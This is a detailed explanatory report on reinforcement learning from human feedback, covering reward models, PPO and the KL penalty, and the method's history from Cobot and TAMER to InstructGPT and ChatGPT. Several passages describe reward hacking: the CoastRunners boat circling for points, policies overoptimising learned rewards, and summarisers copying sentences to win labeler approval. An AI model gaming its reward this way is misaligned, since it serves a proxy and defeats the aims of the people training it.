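# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a research area within reinforcement learning

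## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of what it does. Usually, people compare two outputs and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their picks, and the system then adjusts its behaviour by trial and error until that model scores it highly. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. For language models, RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Researchers disagree about how central RLHF is to reinforcement learning and whether its known faults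 can be fixed.

### Agent, policy, reward and episode

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard refinement, in which a reward h steps ahead is multiplied by γ^h, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The agent aims to find the policy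 with the highest expected return.

The agent has no other source of information about what the task is. Whatever the designer wanted has to be in the reward.

### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

For many tasks, nobody can define success precisely enough to compute it. Even when someone can, rewards given only for success may be too rare for the agent to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for apparent progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that these extra rewards often go to behaviour that tends to accompany success but has no value of its own.

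The computer game CoastRunners is the textbook example of a faulty reward function. Most people understand the goal to be finishing a boat race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to maximize the score. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the course, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy, so circling was the best strategy under that reward. A better learning algorithm would presumably have found this strategy sooner.

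A designer could fix the reward in CoastRunners by rewarding the agent for finishing the race, but some tasks have no such clear goal. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* compares two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and no obvious function would rank them, yet a reader can usually say which is better. Judging is also far easier than writing for both people and AI models, which Lambert's *Preference Data* lists among the core reasons that training on comparisons works so well. RLHF therefore has people supply judgements, which a model turns into a reward, and the objective can keep changing as people see what the system does.

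### From a pretrained model to a set of comparisons

The standard pipeline for a language model is pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model, and finally RL. Most later work copied the version used for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

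A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model has learned a great deal of information but is poor at answering questions. Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Text on the web often looks like this, and the model was trained only to predict such text.

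Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on a much smaller collection of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote the answers they would want to see for about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from customers and some from the contractors. By imitating these demonstrations, the model learns the general form of a helpful answer. However, imitation provides no information about the model's own answers, including which of them are bad.

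For each prompt, the labelers ranked between four and nine answers, most of them sampled from the fine-tuned models. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons. This data set covered 33,000 prompts. Other developers show labelers two answers and ask them to rate their preference on a scale, such as a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. According to Lambert, the developers who used the eight-point scale, like others, still reduced each rating to a binary label before training, which discards most of the extra detail.

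Because models write differently, comparisons between outputs of the model in training, or of a close relative, are more useful than comparisons between outputs of unrelated models. Outputs from the model in training or a close relative are called on-policy data, although elsewhere in reinforcement learning the term covers only samples from the current policy. A label records only that one answer was preferred to the other, and both may be wrong.

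### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, one that produces a single number for a prompt and answer where the old layer produced the next token. To train it on comparisons, developers need a formula that connects two such numbers to a choice between two answers. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

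P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is one half. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and if A scores 3 points more, it is about 0.95. The formula gives a probability because people's judgments are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices depend on the same single score for each answer.

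The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats the other).

Suppose again that A's score is 1 higher than B's. The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chose A, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if the person chose B. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss. Each choice pushes the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected option. That probability is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if the person chose B, so surprising choices move the scores most.

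The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, ran one reward model over several public data sets. The preferred answers in one set averaged −4.23, while the rejected answers in another averaged 12.08. The researchers warn that these averages can't be used to rank the data sets, because Bradley–Terry scores from different sets have no common zero.

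When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparison pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several closely related pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. They also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters, because training a reward model of that size could be unstable. In a cross-validation test, reward models of this kind predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. The small drop suggests that the models learned something more general than individual labelers' tastes, though all of these labelers had passed the same screening.

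### Reinforcement learning on the learned reward

The language model now becomes the policy. It receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets a score from the reward model, and the episode ends. This one-step decision problem is called a bandit problem. Other RL episodes can be much longer, such as games with thousands of moves. Each token can also be counted as a separate action, but Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning* that many implementations treat the whole answer as one action. This stage needs prompts but no further human labels. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts.

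Choosing words is a discrete step, so a developer cannot differentiate the score with respect to the network's weights and increase it directly by gradient ascent. RL algorithms instead estimate each sampled answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the policy's average. They then adjust the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

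InstructGPT did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between sampling a batch of outputs and updating the policy in several passes over that batch. To keep those passes from changing the policy too much, it clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Changes that would otherwise improve the objective stop improving it once the ratio is outside that range. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39.

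PPO's clip restrains each round of updates. It sets no limit on where the policy ends up after thousands of rounds, and a policy that can go anywhere will eventually find answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as overoptimisation. RLHF therefore adds a second restraint, which ties the policy to a frozen copy of the model from before RL, the reference model. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model, x for a prompt and y for an answer. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is to maximise

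average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over the answers that the policy writes to them. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving away.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may lose variety and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, developers subtract the penalty from the reward, as InstructGPT does for each token, and use PPO to optimize the result. This setup is computationally heavy because PPO needs a value model in addition to the policy, the reward model and the reference model. The value model is trained to estimate the expected return,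 which is used to calculate advantages.

### What the optimum looks like

For any single prompt this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short, and *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, contains a self-contained version. Treat the probability of each answer as a variable, require that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative of the objective to zero. For every answer y this gives

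r(x, y) − β · (log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Hence log(π/π₀) equals r/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating both sides yields the solution, with the constant absorbed into Z(x). Because the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, there is only one such maximum.

For example, suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50 percent, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The better answer's weight is 0.5 × e², or 3.69, and the other's is 0.5 × e⁰, or 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 4.19, gives the better answer a probability of about 88 percent. This policy has an average reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16 for departing from the reference model, for a net of 0.72. A policy that always gave the better answer would have a reward of 1, but its penalty would be 0.5 × log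 2, or about 0.35, for a lower net of 0.65.

With β at 1, the probability of the better answer rises only to 73 percent, and with β at 0.1 the better answer is almost certain. The result depends just as much on the reference model's initial probabilities. If the reference model had given the better answer a probability of 1 percent, the same reward and the original β of 0.5 would raise it only to about 7 percent. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward. At its optimum, RLHF therefore reweights answers the model could already produce. Real training only approximates this optimum, so this description may not fully apply to it.

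*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model acts as a prior belief about what text to write, exp(r/β) acts as evidence, and the optimal policy is the updated belief. The paper proves that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the policy's KL divergence from this updated belief. The argument holds for any source of reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective is the same whether r comes from human preferences or from a verifiable reward, which is computed by a check such as comparison with a known answer.

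If the solution is known, why run RL at all? The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and nobody can add them up. RL approaches the optimum by sampling. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels and trains on the comparisons directly.)

### The pipeline in use

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves. RL also lowered the model's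 performance on several public language benchmarks, but the researchers largely reversed this by mixing pretraining updates into the RL stage.

Pipelines have since grown longer, and RLHF is a smaller part of them. The Rufus-Air recipe of Chang and colleagues has eight stages after pretraining, starting with supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then training in tool use, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is easier to game than a unit test, and a late, short stage gives the policy less time to game it. GRPO has also replaced PPO. It estimates an answer's advantage by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a value model.

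The final stage raised the model's win rate, as judged by another AI model, from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on a benchmark of hard open-ended prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing. The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. One public set contained instructions too complex for the reward model to score reliably, and training on it made the model worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following.

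### Kinds of feedback, and what counts as RLHF

People usually give feedback by comparing outputs, but they can also rate a single output with a number or a thumbs up or down. Ratings are quick to give, but a rater has nothing to compare the output with, and keeping a scale consistent over hundreds of items is hard. Comparisons provide a reference point, which reduces bias and inconsistency according to Kaufmann and colleagues. However, each comparison carries little information, at most one bit if the choice is binary, and a reward model trained on so little can learn to reward an accidental feature of the preferred outputs instead of what made people prefer them.

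In a correction, a person edits the output, or takes over a robot's controls partway through a task, which shows both that something was wrong and what would have been better. Correcting an output takes more effort than judging it, and some skill at the task. Demonstrations take the most effort and skill, because the person has to perform the whole task well. A system that learns only from demonstrations struggles to outperform its teacher, and people do not always demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Kaufmann and colleagues class demonstrations as a way to initialise a system that other feedback then refines, and they have this role in InstructGPT's supervised stage.

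In this report, RLHF means training a policy by RL on a reward learned from human feedback. The feedback is usually comparisons, but ratings and corrections also count when they are used to fit the reward. Imitating demonstrations is supervised learning, not RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is strictly not RLHF either, because it has no RL step, although many writers classify it as such. The human feedback can also be quite indirect. Chang and colleagues call their last training stage RLHF, but they commissioned no new labels and used an existing open reward model. They trained on only the prompts from public preference data, without the human choices.

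## How human feedback became a recognised area of reinforcement learning

RLHF grew out of two small lines of work in reinforcement learning. In one, people gave rewards directly by pressing a key or typing a command. In the other, preference-based RL, people said only which of two behaviours was better. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed that deep neural networks could learn hard tasks from such comparisons. Over the next five years, OpenAI moved the method from simulated robots to pretrained language models. Most of the attention RLHF now gets is due to this work on language models.

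### People as the source of reward

The simplest way to use human judgement in RL is to make a person's approval the reward. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) tried this with Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users talk and act by typing commands. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak blame. Because users' tastes differed, Cobot learned separate values for each user and mixed the resulting policies according to who was in the room.

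Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. It learned suitable behaviour for users with clear, consistent tastes, but its average reward, the usual measure of success in RL, fell. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to the users rather than the learning algorithm. People grew bored with actions they had once liked, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. Reward given directly by people is therefore scarce, and its meaning changes over time.

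Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with the scarcity by training a model to predict the feedback. In their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. A supervised learning algorithm fits a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback for taking action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If the trainer presses nothing, the model does not change, because the trainer may not be paying attention.

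Unlike an ordinary RL agent, a TAMER agent doesn't add up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before giving feedback, so the feedback is a direct label on recent behaviour. The agent still has to work out which action the trainer meant. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to get up a steep hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action. It therefore spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

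When nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, the agents learned much faster at first than those using automatic methods, but their final performance was far lower. By the third game, the TAMER agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone's first paper on TAMER, from 2008, had already reported more than 50. The automatic methods that eventually played best had cleared almost nothing by the third game, but one of them cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents any further.

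RLHF needs both RL and a model of human feedback that can stand in for people. Cobot used RL without such a model. TAMER had one but did not apply RL to it, because the agent only chose the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback.

### Comparisons in place of numbers

A key press still has to be converted into a number, and in many tasks nobody can say what the numbers should be, such as how large a penalty to assign to a patient's death when planning medical treatment. People can often rank outcomes without assigning numbers to them. In 2011, two groups at a machine-learning conference in Athens presented ways for an agent to learn from rankings alone. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to these two papers, which they regard as independent of each other.

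Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag developed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarms of small robots in mind. An engineer may know what a swarm should achieve without knowing how each robot should behave, and so can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the task. Simulators don't help much, because the computation needed grows faster than the size of the swarm and real robots differ slightly from one another. The method therefore needs only an expert who can tell a better performance from a worse one. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the program uses the rankings to estimate how good a policy is. It then searches for a new policy that scores well on this estimate and differs from those the expert has seen, and the cycle repeats.

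The estimate itself is simple. Each demonstration becomes a list of numbers μ, which records the share of time the robot spent in each kind of sensor and motor state. A policy's estimated quality is the weighted sum w · μ. The program looks for small weights w such that

w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 whenever the expert ranked policy i above policy j,

and pays a penalty for each shortfall. This is already a score learned from human rankings, although it applies to a whole run and uses a fixed margin where later work uses Bradley–Terry probabilities. Akrour and colleagues wanted the expert's effort to stay between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. They tested the method on a robot looking for a location in a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their behaviour.

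In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng and colleagues (2011) modified an existing algorithm that tries out actions by running the policy forward from a given state and then trains a classifier to choose among them. They replaced the classifier with label ranking, which learns to order the available actions. In the abstract, they describe the work as a first step toward integrating RL with preference learning, until then a separate subfield. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) titled the extended version *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

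From the start, some researchers learned a score and then searched for a policy that scored well, while others learned the policy more directly. Wirth and colleagues counted both as preference-based RL in their 2017 survey of the area. The systems were still small. In the Akrour group's later work, the tasks had at most four continuous degrees of freedom or a small set of discrete states, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

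### The experiments of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) say that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* follows the same basic approach as that later work. Their contribution was to apply it at a larger scale. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and worked with simulated robots that had dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games without hand-made features.

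Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts, and an RL algorithm updates it to increase the predicted reward. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses one, calls them equal or says they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. A clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps.

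Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers would still favour the better clip, so the predicted probability that a person chooses it can't exceed 95 percent, however large the gap in scores. They also trained several reward models, averaged their scores, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

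The Akrour group had asked people to compare whole runs. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than 10 times as much human time. Contractors who had read only a sentence or two about the task answered a typical query in three to five seconds.

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons produced results close to those of RL with the true reward. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 of its answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. A learned reward can make a task easier to learn by giving credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success.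 On the task with a four-legged robot, human feedback worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number generated by a program, or slightly worse. Agents trained on the program's comparisons came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. The agent trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained by people beat ordinary RL. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, so ordinary RL had little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

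People spent about 30 minutes to 5 hours giving feedback on each task, and they saw less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. However, each task had only one run with human feedback, and one of the researchers supplied the answers on two of the robot tasks. Small differences between human feedback and the alternatives therefore mean little. They don't affect the overall result that a few hours of comparisons can replace a reward function on many of these tasks.

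The method's main purpose was to teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by watching the behaviour.

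In a further test, a program supplied the answers, and agents did poorly when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. The reward model had been trained only on the behaviour of an early policy, and maximising its predictions could lead to strange results. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played endless rallies. This was early evidence in favour of on-policy data, and the same problem later arose with language models.

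Christiano and colleagues also estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Reducing the number of labels further would save little, so human feedback had become affordable for the RL systems of the day.

### What pretraining contributes

In these experiments, the policy started out random. That works for a robot because some random movements are better than others, and a person can see which. It wouldn't work for writing, because a random policy over the 50,257 tokens used by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, produces gibberish, and people can't usefully judge which of two strings of gibberish is the better summary. They would have to teach the network English, one comparison at a time, before they could teach it anything else.

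A foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, removes this obstacle. It already produces sensible text when used as the starting policy, so people can compare outputs that differ in ways they care about. A reward model initialised from it already encodes a great deal about language, so training mainly has to teach it which properties of a text people favour.

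In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one experiment, the model continued excerpts from books, and labelers chose the most positive and happy of four continuations. People preferred the model trained on about 5,000 of these choices to the original 86 percent of the time (the paper's results table lists 88). They also preferred it 77 percent of the time to a model trained by RL on scores from an automatic sentiment classifier. Collecting 10,000 or 20,000 choices made little difference, but results were worse with fewer than 5,000.

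The pretrained model also meant that the labelers had to judge only the style of the continuations. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty, which kept the policy close to the pretrained model, to keep the text coherent and on topic. The labelers didn't need to express a preference for grammatical sentences, because the pretrained model already assigned them a high probability.

Summarisation took more data and went less well. With 60,000 labels, the trained models beat the human-written reference summaries 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent of the time on news articles. These figures overstated how well the models summarised, because they had mostly learned to copy. They copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news, and labellers liked their summaries slightly less than those of a trivial program that copied the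 first three sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When they checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, they found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model with only supervised training. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it was quick, and that they themselves failed to notice because labels were going continuously into a running system. They concluded that labels should arrive in batches, with time to check each batch.

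### From summaries to ChatGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues followed this advice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They sent comparisons out in large batches, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labelers agreed with the researchers. Labelers and researchers agreed 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent among the researchers. The policy now started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts, and the data set grew to 64,832 comparisons.

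People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written references 61 percent of the time. They preferred those from a supervised model ten times as large 43 percent of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback did better than both, partly because its summaries were longer. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred its summaries to the references about 65 percent of the time. The models trained with human feedback also summarized news articles well, although they had not been fine-tuned on them.

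In the same experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percent, and doubling the size of its network raised it by about 1.8 percent. Pretraining a larger model can therefore reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with supervised learning is limited. They paid for thousands of hours of labelling and couldn't afford to spend the same amount on high-quality demonstrations, so their supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The study shows that RLHF beat imitation of these summaries, but not that it would beat imitation of the best demonstrations the same money could have bought.

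InstructGPT extended the method from a single task to nearly anything customers asked for. At first, labelers had to write many of the prompts themselves, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which was bad at following them. Later prompts came mostly from people trying early versions of InstructGPT. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the requests, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in public language data sets, made up only about 18 percent. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two large public collections of language tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time, and the researchers believe the mismatch in tasks helps explain why.

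The often-quoted 85 percent preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because GPT-3 received only the instruction. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt with examples, the figure fell to 71 percent. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of the remaining improvement, and RL with the reward model improved results further. On tasks where the answer should have used only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

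This training took far less computing than pretraining. The RL run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second), and the supervised stage took 4.9. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two stages together added less than 2 percent. Since even the smallest InstructGPT had beaten the largest GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' requests, spending more on such training was a better investment than building larger models. This gave companies that already had a large model a strong commercial reason to invest in it.

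InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although more than 96 percent of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little was code. Much of this ability presumably came from pretraining, and fine-tuning made it easier to use. The model still made simple mistakes. For example, when the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories attributed to experts. It also hedged on easy questions, and the researchers suspect this was because they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

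OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data collection. Anthropic had trained an assistant on human comparisons earlier that year. ChatGPT made RLHF famous, but its popularity is poor evidence of how much RLHF contributed, because ChatGPT also had a free, convenient chat interface. The controlled comparisons for InstructGPT are better evidence.

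### How the method got its name

The vocabulary in the main papers' titles changed from "human preferences" in 2017 and 2019 to "human feedback" in 2020. Kaufmann and colleagues date the term RLHF to work from 2021 and 2022, including the InstructGPT paper and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also applied the term to the earlier experiments of 2017 and 2020. The main text of the 2017 paper calls its method neither RLHF nor "preference-based RL", although Kaufmann and colleagues say that its authors used the latter.

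At first, RLHF and preference-based RL meant much the same thing, namely learning behaviour from relative judgements. Their meanings have since diverged, partly over the kinds of feedback they cover. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict preference-based RL to comparisons and rankings of whole runs, states or actions. They use RLHF to cover all of these, as well as numerical ratings, corrections, advice about actions, comments in ordinary language and signals that people give unintentionally.

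Researchers also tend to distinguish the two by algorithm, associating RLHF with reward models and deep neural networks, and preference-based RL with older methods that learn a policy directly. This division isn't reliable either, because some researchers limit preference-based RL to direct policy learning, whereas Wirth and colleagues included learned rewards. A reader who sees either name in a paper has to check what the system learned from and whether it had a reward model.

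### Signs of recognition

In 2017, Wirth and colleagues surveyed preference-based RL as a field of its own, whereas the survey that Kaufmann and colleagues first released in 2023 treats it as a part of RLHF. Hüllermeier co-wrote both the 2012 paper on preference-based RL and the 2023 survey. Lambert's book on RLHF first appeared online in 2025 and was published as a textbook in 2026.

Institutions outside this group of specialists have also adopted the term. In March 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced that Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on the foundations of RL. In its press release, the ACM cited the RLHF used in ChatGPT as an example of the field's achievements, alongside AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading Go players. This shows how the ACM presents RL to the public,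 which may differ from how the two laureates see it.

The call for papers for the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, a specialist meeting, lists RLHF among its topics. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which is much broader, had an oral session called "Reinforcement Learning: RLHF and Post-training". The organisers of both therefore treat RLHF as part of RL, although a session title does not show how important a part it is.

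A language model classified 457 papers from three conferences between 2019 and 2026 as "alignment training". This count is a rough measure of the amount of research, and the category is broader than RLHF, so the number of papers on RLHF itself is probably smaller.

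## Two views of RLHF's place in reinforcement learning

Conference organisers count RLHF as part of reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about how central it is. Some hold that RLHF addresses where the reward comes from, a problem RL had left to the designer. Others hold that it is barely RL, because it applies RL's algorithms only briefly, and to a reward that only imitates human opinion. The critics include Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo.

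### A reward nobody has written

RL theory mostly takes the reward as given and studies how an agent can collect more of it. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel asked what reward a general-purpose agent should have, and Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary". For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be getting nuts. Games come with such a reward, but a household robot or a car in busy traffic, two examples from Kaufmann and colleagues, has none until someone decides what counts as doing well.

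Kaufmann and colleagues describe the objective in RLHF as "defined and iteratively refined by the human in the loop", whereas in classical RL the designer fixes it in advance. Their survey leaves out systems in which people only help an agent learn a reward that already exists. In the work they cover, human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective, so a better optimiser would not remove the need for feedback.

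In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues built a research agenda on this idea at DeepMind. They start from an environment with no reward function, where the agent acts, observes the results, and can exchange information with a user. A solution is a policy that behaves as the user intends, and the environment alone can't determine whether a policy does so. Ordinary RL is the special case in which the user communicates by specifying a function that returns a number at each step.

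Reward modelling separates learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. It assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

If the second assumption holds, the user can leave credit assignment to the agent. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions led to a result, such as which moves won a game of Go. People need to know this already to demonstrate a task or to rate single actions by their long-term merit, as TAMER's trainers did. Because people can judge an outcome without knowing this, an agent trained on such judgments may come to perform the task far better than they could.

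Leike and colleagues use AlphaGo's Move 37 to illustrate why human intentions are needed. No human would have recommended the move, yet it turned a game in AlphaGo's favour. Developers want surprising solutions like this but don't want an agent to exploit a bug in a simulator. Both can earn a high score, so telling them apart requires knowing what the user intends.

If acceptable behaviour is possible at all, some reward function makes it optimal. One such function gives the agent a reward every few steps if and only if its history of actions and observations is one the user would accept. Leike and colleagues call this example trivial, and the whole difficulty is then learning such a function from a practical amount of feedback.

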